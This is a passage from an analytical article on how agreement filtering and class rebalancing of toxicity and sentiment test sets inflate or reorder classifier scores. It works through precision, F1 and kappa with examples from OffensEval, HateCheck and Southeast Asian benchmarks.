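|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit on accuracy | 99% | 90% | 66% |
| Best result after fine-tuning or with examples | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 94% | 81% | 60% |

The estimated limit falls by 33 percentage points between tweets with unanimous labels and tweets with three-to-two splits, and GPT-4o's accuracy falls by 34. So chance in the answer key could account for nearly all of GPT-4o's drop in percentage points.

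GPT-4o seems worse at telling which label most people would choose when opinion is closely divided. Random guessing would score 50% at every level of agreement. GPT-4o covers about 90% of the distance from that score to the limit on unanimous tweets, but only about 60% on three-to-two tweets. The fine-tuned models get much closer to the limit. The test set has roughly 850 three-to-two tweets, too few to distinguish a score of 65% from one of 66%.

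These limits are estimates that rest on the same assumptions as the vote model. A different curve could fit the same vote counts and give somewhat different limits. But the overall results look plausible. The estimated limit across all agreement levels is about 87%, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 84.2%. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar 83.6% for the newer Qwen3 8B with a more elaborate training method. A much stronger model would face the same limit on the three-to-two tweets, because the limit comes from the votes.

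The OffensEval data allow a more direct check. When Leonardelli and colleagues relabelled 1,173 of the contest's tweets, their majority label differed from the official one on 75. About half of those were among the 113 tweets on which their annotators split three to two. The two sets of labels differ on roughly a third of the three-to-two tweets, compared with about 3.5% of the others. A model that gave the official labels as its answers would score only about 67% on the three-to-two tweets when graded against the new labels. The relabelling used slightly different guidelines, so not all of the disagreement is due to chance, but the result is close to the estimated limit for the other dataset.

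### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Researchers often claim that a model cannot agree with annotators more than annotators agree with each other. Mozetič and colleagues argued similarly for Twitter sentiment, as did Delaval and colleagues for French toxicity. If this were true, a model that matched human agreement could not improve further on its test set, and people building test sets could justify agreement filtering as a way to raise the highest achievable score.

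A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. In the vote model, each annotator independently gives a post one of two labels with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Two random annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always predicts the majority label agrees with a random annotator with probability max(p, 1 − p). This is higher unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, when the two are equal, because annotators sometimes choose the less common label and the model never does. At p = 0.7, two annotators agree 58% of the time, while the model agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

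A model can score higher against the majority label of several annotators than against one person's label, because the majority label varies less. If 70% of the population would give a post the same label (p = 0.7), the majority of five annotators matches that label 84% of the time. The maximum score therefore depends on the number of annotators per post, even if the posts and the level of agreement are the same.

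In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated annotators to test whether agreement between annotators limits model performance. In their simplest simulation, two annotators followed the same rule with a lot of random variation. A model learned from 1,000 items, each labelled by one of the two, and was compared with both on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The corresponding kappa scores were 0.16 and 0.35.

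Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by making one annotator stricter than the other, making both more consistent, and hiding from the model a feature that the annotators used. The model still beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, including one that they consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, a small difference in strictness and a model missing some information. A difference in strictness helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

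Human agreement exceeded the model's score mainly when the model gave noisy answers. When the model always gave its most likely answer, this happened in only one of 27 combinations, where the annotators were very consistent, shared the same threshold and relied more on the feature that the model lacked. Older classifiers probably missed much of what annotators notice in a text, which may be why human agreement long looked like a ceiling on model scores. In the simplest simulation, runs with higher annotator agreement tended to have higher model scores (correlation of 0.48), so agreement can help predict a model's score without limiting it.

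Simulated items with one or two features are far simpler than tweets, but real systems have also scored above human agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems, on tasks from medical text to deception detection. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that language models did better than individual annotators on three of five offensive-language datasets and were competitive on the other two.

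A model that reaches the human agreement rate may still have room to improve. Its score is limited by how reliably the test labels reflect the wider population's judgement, which a test-set builder can improve by collecting more votes per post as well as by dropping posts with low agreement.

### Whether filtering changes model rankings

Many people use test sets to choose between models. A filter that raised every score but kept the models in the same order would do these people little harm.

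Lu and colleagues' accuracy results are reassuring because the top six models rank in the same order on all the tweets and on the unanimous ones: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, o1, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B. Only some of the lower places change. On three-to-two tweets the same four models lead, although Claude 3.5 scores about a tenth of a point higher than GPT-4o. The best and worst models are six points apart on these tweets, compared with 15 on unanimous ones.

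The model with the highest F1 changes when only unanimous tweets are kept. On all tweets, the three models are nearly tied, with Llama 3 70B at 71.1%, Claude 3.5 at 70.9% and GPT-4o at 70.3%. On unanimous tweets, GPT-4o leads with 85.2%, followed by Claude 3.5 with 83.1% and Llama 3 70B with 81.4%. GPT-4o flags fewer of the contested tweets, which lowers its F1 on the full set.

Muhumuza and colleagues' results show a similar effect on HateXplain. They trained BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators, averaging the layers' predictions.

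| Training method | All posts | Unanimous posts | Contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.691 | 0.801 | 0.579 |
| Soft labels | 0.691 | 0.802 | 0.577 |
| Separate layer per annotator | 0.688 | 0.826 | 0.545 |

On the full test set, the three models are practically tied. After a unanimity filter, the model with separate layers is about 2.5 points ahead, although it is the worst of the three on contested posts. Its weakness is mostly on contested posts whose majority label is "offensive", where it gets only 24.5% right, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels. The filter removes about two thirds of all posts labelled offensive, so it hides most of this weakness. The differences amount to roughly 24 unanimous posts and 32 contested ones, and the paper tests only one small model family on one dataset.

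Annotator agreement in the test set can also affect how training sets compare. Leonardelli and colleagues trained one BERT model on tweets with unanimous labels and another on tweets where annotators split three to two. On unanimous test tweets, the first model scored much higher, with an F1 of 0.847 against 0.662. On three-to-two test tweets, it scored slightly lower, at 0.552 against 0.567. A test set filtered to unanimous tweets would therefore strongly favor the first model, even though the results give little reason to prefer either model for contested tweets.

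Rankings can change more when the target is the distribution of votes instead of the majority label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how annotators would divide on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. They compared models trained to reason through problems with verifiable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models came closer to the actual vote shares in 62% of comparisons on random samples, but in only 18% on items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. Ni and colleagues did not calculate F1 on these items because they consider predicting a majority label ill-defined when people are so divided.

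Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, report that larger models outperformed smaller ones only on questions where human annotators agreed. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, which can process video frames as well as text, on PoliTok-DE, a collection of TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony. Annotators had answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed. The "agreement" group contained the two questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, which asked whether a post was political and whether it was about Saxony. The other three, the "disagreement" group, asked whether a post was intolerant, whether it was meant to entertain through sensation or parody, and whether it encouraged reflection.

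On the agreement questions, the largest Qwen model had the best F1 in its family (0.95 and 0.84), while the two larger Gemma models were nearly level. For the disagreement questions, Ruiz and colleagues used the Brier score, here the average squared gap between the share of a model's five runs that answered yes and the share of annotators who did, so lower is better. On intolerance, the middle-sized model did best in both families. The middle-sized Gemma model scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31, while the middle-sized Qwen model scored 0.12 and the largest 0.20. The largest Qwen model was the best in its family on the other two questions.

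This is weak evidence about agreement filters. The two groups contain the same 300 posts but differ in the question asked and in the metric, so the results don't show how the models would rank on contested and unanimous posts for a single question. All six models also did poorly on the question about sensational entertainment. Their Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the highest score possible for a program that always predicted an even split.

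Models near the top of an accuracy ranking may not be interchangeable, even when filtering leaves the ranking unchanged. Lu and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models. Kappa was generally above 0.6 on tweets that annotators labelled unanimously. On tweets that split annotators three to two, it was below 0.4 for many pairs, including models with similar accuracy. The lowest value was 0.28, between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Replacing one model with another would therefore change decisions mostly on contested posts, which a filtered test set leaves out.

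## How rebalancing the classes changes precision, F1 and accuracy

An agreement filter changes which posts a model has to classify. Rebalancing can change the score even when the remaining posts and their labels stay the same, because several metrics weight a model's results on toxic and clean posts by how many of each the test set contains.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Take a test set of N posts with prevalence π. It contains πN toxic posts, and the model flags a share of them equal to its recall. It also contains (1 − π)N clean posts, and the model flags a share of those equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the number of toxic posts flagged divided by the number of all posts flagged, so N cancels out:

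precision = recall·π / (recall·π + false positive rate·(1 − π))

Suppose a toxicity detector has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Among 10,000 posts, half of them toxic, it flags 4,250 toxic posts and 500 clean ones. If 10% are toxic, it flags 850 toxic posts and 900 clean ones. If 1% are toxic, it flags 85 toxic posts and 990 clean ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

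| Measure | 50% toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Kappa against the answer key | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy if always "clean" | 50% | 90% | 99% |

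Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean posts that the model passes. It stays put because each half comes from one class only. ROC AUC stays put for the same reason. (On real samples all these measures wobble a little from draw to draw, but they have no tendency to rise or fall with prevalence.)

Accuracy weights the detector's success rates on toxic and clean posts by class size, so it approaches the 90% rate on clean posts as toxic posts become rarer. A program that always answers "clean" is more accurate than the detector at 10% prevalence and nine points ahead at 1%, although its balanced accuracy is always 50%.

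In macro-F1, the score for one class depends on how common the other classes are, as Opitz points out, even though researchers often choose the metric because it gives every class equal weight. At 1% prevalence, the detector's macro-F1 is 0.55, and the program that labels everything "clean" gets 0.50.

Average precision also depends on class balance. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, generated scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated every negative case 99 times to bring prevalence down to 1%. ROC AUC was 0.866 in both sets, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking's average precision would have fallen from about 0.51 to 0.01, so 0.354 is a much better result at 1% prevalence than it would be in the balanced set.

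The formula also fits measured data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that one detector's precision was 1.00 on a pool where all cases were positive, 0.91 where 82% were positive, and 0.183 where 10.5% were positive. The formula predicts 0.177 for the third pool, whereas using the average of the first two results would give 0.955. This is an extreme case because the detector had a false positive rate of 0.36. The 1.00 is also uninformative, because a pool without negatives cannot produce false positives.

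A model with a very low false positive rate loses much less precision when the positive class is rare. The text-message spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) has a recall of 98.66% and a false positive rate of 0.82%. Its precision is about 99% on a balanced test set and 86% when 5% of messages are spam.

### Balancing can change which model wins

A change in the share of toxic posts can affect one model's F1 more than another's, and so reverse their ranking. On the Reddit sample, where 14.6% of posts were toxic, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.76 and GPT-5-mini had 0.67. GPT-5-mini caught nearly all the toxic posts but wrongly flagged about 16% of the clean ones, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4-mini. If the builders had balanced the sample by dropping clean posts at random, GPT-5.4-mini would have scored about 0.86 and GPT-5-mini about 0.91. GPT-5-mini overtakes GPT-5.4-mini when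 roughly 30% of the posts are toxic.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that the same can happen with the area under the precision-recall curve, even though it covers every threshold. They warn that a researcher could pick the class ratio at which a favoured model wins, and suggest plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting one number. At 1% prevalence, precision depends mostly on small differences in false positive rate. For example, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates a precision of 0.57 for a single detector of AI-generated images and 0.13 for an ensemble whose false positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

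Switching to a metric that ignores prevalence does not settle which model is better. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for language models that act as judges, partly because estimating how common something is requires good performance on both classes. But balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have on a balanced test set, so it ranks GPT-5-mini above GPT-5.4-mini (0.91 against 0.87) at any prevalence, including those at which most of GPT-5-mini's flags would be wrong. That ranking may suit someone who wants to miss as little as possible, but it would be a poor guide for a platform with few moderators.

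### Kappa moves too

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often annotators use each label. Suppose two annotators agree on 92 of 100 posts. If each calls half the posts toxic, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.84. If each calls six posts toxic, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and kappa is 0.29.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every label as if annotators had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa, arguing that high reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the items are alike. The example gives Kraemer some support. Each annotator labels six posts toxic, but they agree on only two of the ten posts that at least one of them labels toxic. Their raw agreement is still 92%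 because they agree that the other 90 posts are clean.

Alternatives to kappa can give the opposite result. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several coefficients on a table where two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, all 90 in the same category. Kappa is −0.05, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.89. On the 92-post example, AC1 would be 0.91 if each annotator labelled six posts toxic and 0.84 if each labelled fifty, so the annotators score higher on this measure when toxicity is rare. For a real hate speech dataset, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, report 72% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.58.

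Someone who builds a test set by balancing the posts before anyone labels them will tend to report a higher kappa than someone who labels a random sample, even if the annotators are equally careful. This makes a fixed kappa cut-off such as 0.667 hard to defend for test sets with very different class shares.

### How builders rebalance

Dropping clean posts at random keeps the formula valid. Recall doesn't change, and the expected false positive rate stays the same because the remaining clean posts are a random sample of the original ones.

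Repeating toxic comments to rebalance a test set keeps the recall estimate valid but adds no information. If a set has 56 toxic comments and the builder counts each one 17 times, recall appears to rest on 952 comments, but its true margin of error is still that of a sample of 56. Software that treats the copies as separate comments will report a margin about a quarter as wide as the true one.

Neither randomly dropping posts nor repeating them saves annotation work, because both happen after the posts have been labelled. To reduce that work, a dataset builder has to find likely toxic posts before annotators see them, usually with keywords or a classifier, and this selection changes the kinds of posts in each class.

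In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted slurs and swear words in three English Twitter datasets. The tweets in Davidson came from searches for slurs and from the timelines of the users those searches found. Founta began as a random sample, which was then boosted using word lists and negative sentiment. The tweets in AbuseEval came from searches for less direct phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control".

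| Dataset | Abusive tweets with a slur or swear word | Normal tweets with a slur or swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 98% | 96% |
| Founta | 54% | 8% |
| AbuseEval | 26% | 6% |

In Davidson, even the normal tweets nearly all contain a slur or swear word, so they are much harder to recognize as clean than ordinary posts. The three datasets also define abuse differently, which explains some of the variation in the middle column. The counts also depend on how a program matches words. Rahman and colleagues took their word list from the same two sources, but by their figures only about 9% of Founta's hateful tweets lack a listed word, compared with the 46% that Yin and Zubiaga found.

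These differences matter because models perform differently on posts with and without such words. Rahman and colleagues trained and tested BERT on their own dataset of tweets. It caught 55% of the hateful tweets that contained known hate words and 27% of those that did not. It wrongly flagged 17% of non-hateful tweets with hate words and 4% of those without. Only 15 hateful test tweets had no hate words, so the 27% is four tweets. The gap in false positives is more reliable because it is based on several hundred tweets. Current language models may well depend less on individual words.

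For example, suppose that 3% of posts on a platform are hateful, and that half of the hateful posts and 10% of the clean ones contain hate words. A builder tests BERT only on posts with hate words, finds a recall of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.17, and uses the formula to adjust precision to 3% prevalence, which gives 0.09. On all the platform's posts, BERT's recall would be about 0.41 and its precision about 0.20. The keyword sample overstates recall and understates precision, and adjusting for class shares can't correct either error.

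Selection by classifier has a similar weakness. Rahman and colleagues trained five types of model on each of five older datasets, kept tweets that any of these models scored above a threshold, and sent a random selection to annotators. About 14% were hateful, compared with less than 3% of Twitter posts in general. Unlike a keyword search, this method can find hate speech that contains no listed keywords. But a hateful tweet that all the models missed could not enter the dataset, so measured recall is probably too high for any detector that misses similar tweets.

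*ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, combines keyword and random sampling. Its builders sorted conversations into six groups by the share of sentences containing keywords (0%, 5%, up to 25%) and drew at random from each group. Builders who record each group's size in the original pool can weight the results to match that pool, which a plain keyword search does not allow.

### Correcting a score to a chosen prevalence

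If the posts within each class are representative, a reader can convert a published precision to the real prevalence without retesting the model. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, multiply the number of correct flags by the ratio of real prevalence to test-set prevalence, and the number of false alarms by the corresponding ratio for clean posts. On a balanced set of 1,000 posts, the detector from the table makes 425 correct flags and 50 false alarms. At 10% prevalence, these become 425 × 0.1/0.5 = 85 correct flags and 50 × 0.9/0.5 = 90 false alarms, so the precision is again 85/(85 + 90) = 0.49.

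In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) use the same calculation to report precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve at an agreed reference prevalence, whatever the prevalence in the test set. An older method was to drop examples at random until the set had the desired class shares, repeat this many times and average the scores. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, the calculation gave almost the same values as averaging 1,000 such repetitions.

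Siblini and colleagues suggest setting the reference prevalence to the lowest value a user expects when the aim is to anticipate the worst case before deployment, and to a historical average when monitoring a model over time. A reference of 50% reproduces the scores of a balanced test set. On four datasets with less than 1% positives, metrics calibrated to 50% ranked models more like ROC AUC than like the original precision-based metrics.

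All these corrections assume that recall and the false positive rate are the same in deployment as on the test set. Selecting posts by keyword breaks that assumption, and a different definition of toxicity can too. An agreement filter also breaks it, because it removes posts on which the model does worse. The corrections also assume that the threshold stays the same. Keeping it fixed is often a bad idea for a detector that outputs a number, since a threshold that works well on balanced data may produce far too many false alarms when toxic posts are rare. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues with 10% positives, five reasonable rules for choosing the threshold gave precisions from 0.35 to 0.70 on the same scores. A precision of 0.08 at 1% prevalence may therefore be partly due to the threshold.

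Sampling error also limits the corrections. Suppose annotators label 10,000 random posts and find 400 toxic ones, and the builder then keeps only 400 of the 9,600 clean posts. The margin of error on a false positive rate of 0.10 grows from about ±0.6 percentage points to ±3. Adjusted back to 4% prevalence, the detector's precision could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.33, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 if the full set had been kept.

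Brabec and colleagues show how quickly such errors grow when the false positive rate is small. For a detector with a recall of 0.60 ± 0.06 and a false positive rate of 0.001 ± 0.0005, the upper and lower bounds on precision can be 31 points apart. They also tested an image classifier on a collection where one picture in a thousand showed an agama, a kind of lizard. They drew 30 random subsets of 5,000 pictures at 1% prevalence, and the resulting precision-recall curves varied considerably. Applying the formula to the full collection gave a single curve.

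In 2018, Brabec and Machlica wanted test sets to resemble real data as closely as possible, ideally with no sampling. Brabec's 2020 paper drops that goal and recommends collecting enough of each class to measure recall and the false positive rate well, keeping every post, and calculating the other metrics.

### What a balanced set is good for

The argument for balancing the classes is strongest for recall, because the 694 toxic comments in *ToxiFrench* give a much smaller margin of error than the about 56 expected in a random sample of the same size.

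A balanced set gives a less exact estimate of precision than a random sample of the same size, because precision at low prevalence depends mostly on the false positive rate, and a balanced set has fewer clean posts to measure that rate with. With 1,388 labelled posts in each case and precision adjusted to 4% prevalence, the example detector's margin of error would be about ±4.4 points from a balanced set and ±3.8 from a random sample, if the true prevalence is known. A split of roughly one toxic post to seven clean ones would give the smallest margin, but the improvement is small (±3.5). A balanced set therefore makes the recall estimate steadier and the precision estimate only slightly less exact, provided the builder can find 694 toxic posts that are typical of toxic posts in general, which is the expensive part.

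### Three classes and the neutral posts

The binary formula for adjusting precision to a new class balance needs only the true and false positive rates. With three sentiment classes, the precision of "positive" depends separately on how often the model gives that label to negative posts and to neutral ones, so a reader needs the full confusion matrix, which few papers publish.

Shrinking the neutral class can change which system wins, just as adding toxic posts can. Opitz reports recall by class for the leading systems in a 2017 SemEval contest on tweet sentiment. One of the two official winners recognised 51% of neutral tweets and 88% and 65% of the other two classes. The fifth-placed system recognised 64% of neutral tweets and 70% and 67% of the others. Nearly half of the test tweets were neutral, and the fifth-placed system was slightly more accurate overall (66.4% against 65.8%). The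 contest ranked systems by average recall, which treats the classes as equally common, and on that measure the joint winner led by 68.1% to 66.9%. If 70% of tweets were neutral, the fifth-placed system would lead in accuracy by about six points.

The main score in the 2016 contest averages F1 over positive and negative tweets only, but it still depends on the share of neutral tweets. A classifier that gets 80% of every class right and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels scores 0.73 if 60% of tweets are neutral and the rest are evenly split. It scores 0.80 with three equal classes and 0.84 with no neutral tweets, because there are fewer neutral tweets to mistake for positive or negative ones. Its accuracy is 80% in all three cases.

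Dataset builders sometimes remove neutral tweets selectively rather than at random. Nakov and colleagues removed tweets that contained no word from a sentiment lexicon. This presumably removed many of the easiest neutral tweets and kept those that use a word like "happy" or "terrible" without expressing a feeling. Recall on the neutral class would then be lower than on ordinary neutral tweets, and the other classes would lose tweets that express sentiment without such words.

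Removing the neutral class changes the task. A three-class model has to decide whether a post expresses sentiment and, if so, whether it is positive or negative, while a two-class test leaves out the first decision. If the model may still answer "neutral", every such answer counts as an error. If it must choose positive or negative, it will label some of the posts it would have called neutral correctly, so even recall on those two classes is not comparable with recall on the three-class test. No correction for prevalence can recover the three-class score, because a test set without neutral posts cannot show how often the model labels them positive or negative.

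## Filtering and rebalancing applied to the same test set

Leonardelli and colleagues published the vote counts for all 10,753 of their tweets, so we can calculate how filtering and rebalancing together would change one model's score. The calculation below uses their tweet counts and assumed accuracies close to those Lu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on the same tweets.

| Annotators' votes | Non-offensive tweets | Assumed accuracy | Offensive tweets | Assumed accuracy |
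|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 3,669 | 95% | 866 | 90% |
| Four to one | 2,043 | 85% | 1,113 | 80% |
| Three to two | 1,673 | 60% | 1,389 | 60% |
| Total | 7,385 | | 3,368 | |

On the full set, the model correctly flags 0.90 × 866 + 0.80 × 1,113 + 0.60 × 1,389 = 2,503 offensive tweets. It wrongly flags 0.05 × 3,669 + 0.15 × 2,043 + 0.40 × 1,673 = 1,159 non-offensive ones. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all offensive tweets, or 5,006 / (3,662 + 3,368) = 0.71.

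The next table shows the same calculation for four other test sets made from the same tweets. Filtering here means keeping only tweets on which all annotators agreed, and balancing means dropping non-offensive tweets at random until the classes are the same size.

| Test set | Tweets | Offensive share | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,753 | 31% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 81.2% |
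| Balanced only | 6,736 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 79.3% |
| Filtered only | 4,535 | 19% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 94.0% |
| Filtered, then balanced | 1,732 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| Balanced, then filtered | 2,539 | 34% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 93.3% |

With the same predictions, the model's F1 is 0.71 on the full test set and 0.92 after filtering and balancing. Balancing raises F1 only by removing false positives, while filtering changes recall and the false positive rate. Accuracy falls slightly with balancing because the model is better on non-offensive tweets, which then get less weight. Balancing can therefore appear to make the test harder judged by accuracy, or easier judged by F1.

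A looser filter that accepts four matching votes has a smaller effect. It keeps 7,691 tweets and gives an F1 of 0.81. Balancing the labels then cuts the set to 3,958 tweets and raises the F1 to 0.87.

The usual error margins do not capture these effects. Filtering and then balancing discards 84% of the tweets, but the 95% margin on recall only grows from about ±1.5 percentage points to ±2. A researcher would report a recall of 0.90 with a narrow margin, even though recall on the whole collection is 0.74.

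Correcting for prevalence doesn't help much either. Adjusting the final F1 to the original offensive share of 31% gives 0.90, still far above 0.71.

### The same final score from a different collection

In this example, balancing alone adds 0.07 to F1, filtering alone adds 0.14, and both together add 0.21. The projection onto the 400,000 tweets originally collected by Leonardelli and colleagues shows that the two gains add up only by coincidence, because of the example's particular counts. About 11% of those 400,000 tweets are offensive, and annotators would agree unanimously on far more of the tweets.

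If the model had the same accuracies at each level of agreement, its F1 would be:

- 0.60 on the whole pool
- 0.81 after balancing alone
- 0.63 after filtering alone
- 0.92 after filtering and then balancing

Filtering alone barely raises F1. Recall rises from 0.75 to 0.90, but the offensive share drops from 11% to 5%, so precision slips from 0.50 to 0.48 even though the remaining tweets are easier. Balancing then removes most of the false alarms, and F1 rises by 0.29.

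The final score is 0.92 in both cases because it depends only on how the model does on unanimous tweets. So a published F1 of 0.92 on a filtered and balanced set is compatible with 0.71 on one unfiltered collection and 0.60 on another. (The second figure may be too low, because a model would probably do somewhat better on the easier tweets that make up most of the pool.)

### The order of the steps

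If a builder balances the set before filtering it, the set does not stay balanced. The unanimity rule removes 74% of the offensive tweets but only 50% of the non-offensive ones. Starting from 3,368 of each, it leaves 866 offensive tweets and about 1,673 non-offensive ones, so 34% of the remaining tweets are offensive.

The two orders give similar F1 scores (0.90 and 0.92), but readers can get a badly wrong idea of the set's class balance. If a paper reports balanced sampling followed by an agreement filter but omits the final class counts, readers may believe that half the posts are offensive. They would then misjudge both the precision and the score of a trivial program. A program that flags every post gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.51 on this one.

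Balancing often has to come before annotation to save work, but at that stage a builder can balance only the predicted classes. Leonardelli and colleagues did this, and only 19% of the tweets on which all five annotators agreed are offensive. Equalizing the classes would then require discarding 2,803 of the unanimous non-offensive tweets.

Using a classifier to choose posts can also filter out contested ones before anyone labels them. In the published counts, annotators were unanimous on 53% of the tweets on which all five classifiers agreed and on 36% of the others. Filling each class with confidently classified posts will therefore yield fewer contested ones, even without an agreement rule.

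A builder can avoid the order problem by collecting more posts than the final set needs, filtering them, and filling equal quotas from what remains. The number of extra posts needed depends on the class that loses the most to filtering. Annotators agreed unanimously on only 26% of the offensive tweets, so a builder who wanted 500 that passed the filter would need to start with nearly 2,000.

#### Sampling by toxicity score

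A builder can also balance the classes in a way that raises the share of contested posts. In the Jigsaw data, a comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who called it toxic. If a builder draws equal numbers of comments from four score bands (up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), half the sample comes from the two middle bands, where annotators disagreed most. The sample over-represents contested comments if clear ones are much more common in the source, as they are in most collections.

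Applying the same bands to Leonardelli and colleagues' votes gives an estimate of the effect on a score. The three-to-two splits fall in the two middle bands, so taking 1,389 tweets from each band makes them 50% of the sample, compared with 28% of the annotated tweets and about 12% of the projected pool. The imaginary model gets an F1 of 0.73 on this sample and 0.92 on the unanimous balanced set, although the two classes are the same size in both.

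A score-band sample is useful for studying how models handle disagreement, but it is a poor basis for estimating an overall error rate unless the builder also reports how many of the source comments fell in each band.

### HateCheck documents a small filter

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short English test sentences for *HATECHECK* instead of collecting posts. Each of its 29 tests covers one kind of content, such as direct threats, reclaimed slurs or replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. Most sentences come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the team filled in with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

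The team decided in advance whether each sentence was hateful, and five annotators then checked it. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 3,879 of the 3,901 sentences, and the team dropped the other 22. Unlike an ordinary agreement filter, this rule would also drop a sentence if all five annotators agreed on the opposite label.

Dropping only those 22 would have left some groups with fewer sentences than others. For example, if annotators disagreed about a sentence on immigrants but not about the same sentence on women, the set would lose only the one about immigrants. To keep comparisons between groups fair, Röttger and colleagues removed all 173 sentences made from the same templates, including about 150 on which annotators had agreed with the intended label.

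Filtering removed 96 hateful sentences (3.6% of that class) and 77 non-hateful ones (6.2%), so the hateful share rose from 68.2% to 68.8%. Dropping these sentences could raise a model's overall accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, even if the model had got all 173 wrong. Readers can check the effect themselves because the team also released the annotations for the dropped sentences.

The team did not balance the classes, but this matters less because it reports accuracy separately for each test, and every sentence in a test has the same correct label. Accuracy is therefore the share of hateful sentences correctly flagged or of harmless ones correctly left unflagged, and neither share depends on how common hateful sentences are in the full set. Perspective, for instance, scored 100% on direct threats and 28% on reclaimed slurs, a difference that a single F1 score would hide.

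Röttger's team made a much larger selection before any annotator saw a sentence. It started with 59 candidate kinds of content, from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and kept only those for which it could write sentences with a clear label. It left out hateful humour, among others, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values. This selection helps explain the very high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). A table of the sentences dropped after annotation cannot show how models would have done on hateful jokes.

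### BHASA and SEA-HELM

Multilingual test suites for language models usually take their sentiment and toxicity data from older datasets. Each reuse adds another round of sampling, and readers have to piece together the data's history from several papers. *BHASA* (Leong, Susanto and colleagues, 2023) draws on older datasets in this way for Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite that BHASA later became. AI Singapore, the research programme behind both, publishes the data with short descriptions in *SEA Sentiment Analysis* and *SEA Toxicity Detection*.

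| Task and language | Source dataset | Classes in BHASA | Texts available | BHASA sample | SEA-HELM sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Indonesian | NusaX | 3 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Sentiment, Vietnamese | UIT-VSFC | 3 | 3,166 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment, Thai | Wisesight | 4 | 2,671 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment, Tamil | IndicSentiment | 2 | 999 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, Indonesian | MLHSD | 3 | 13,169 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
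| Toxicity, Vietnamese | ViHSD | 3 | 6,680 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, Thai | Thai Toxicity Tweet | 2 | 2,160 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

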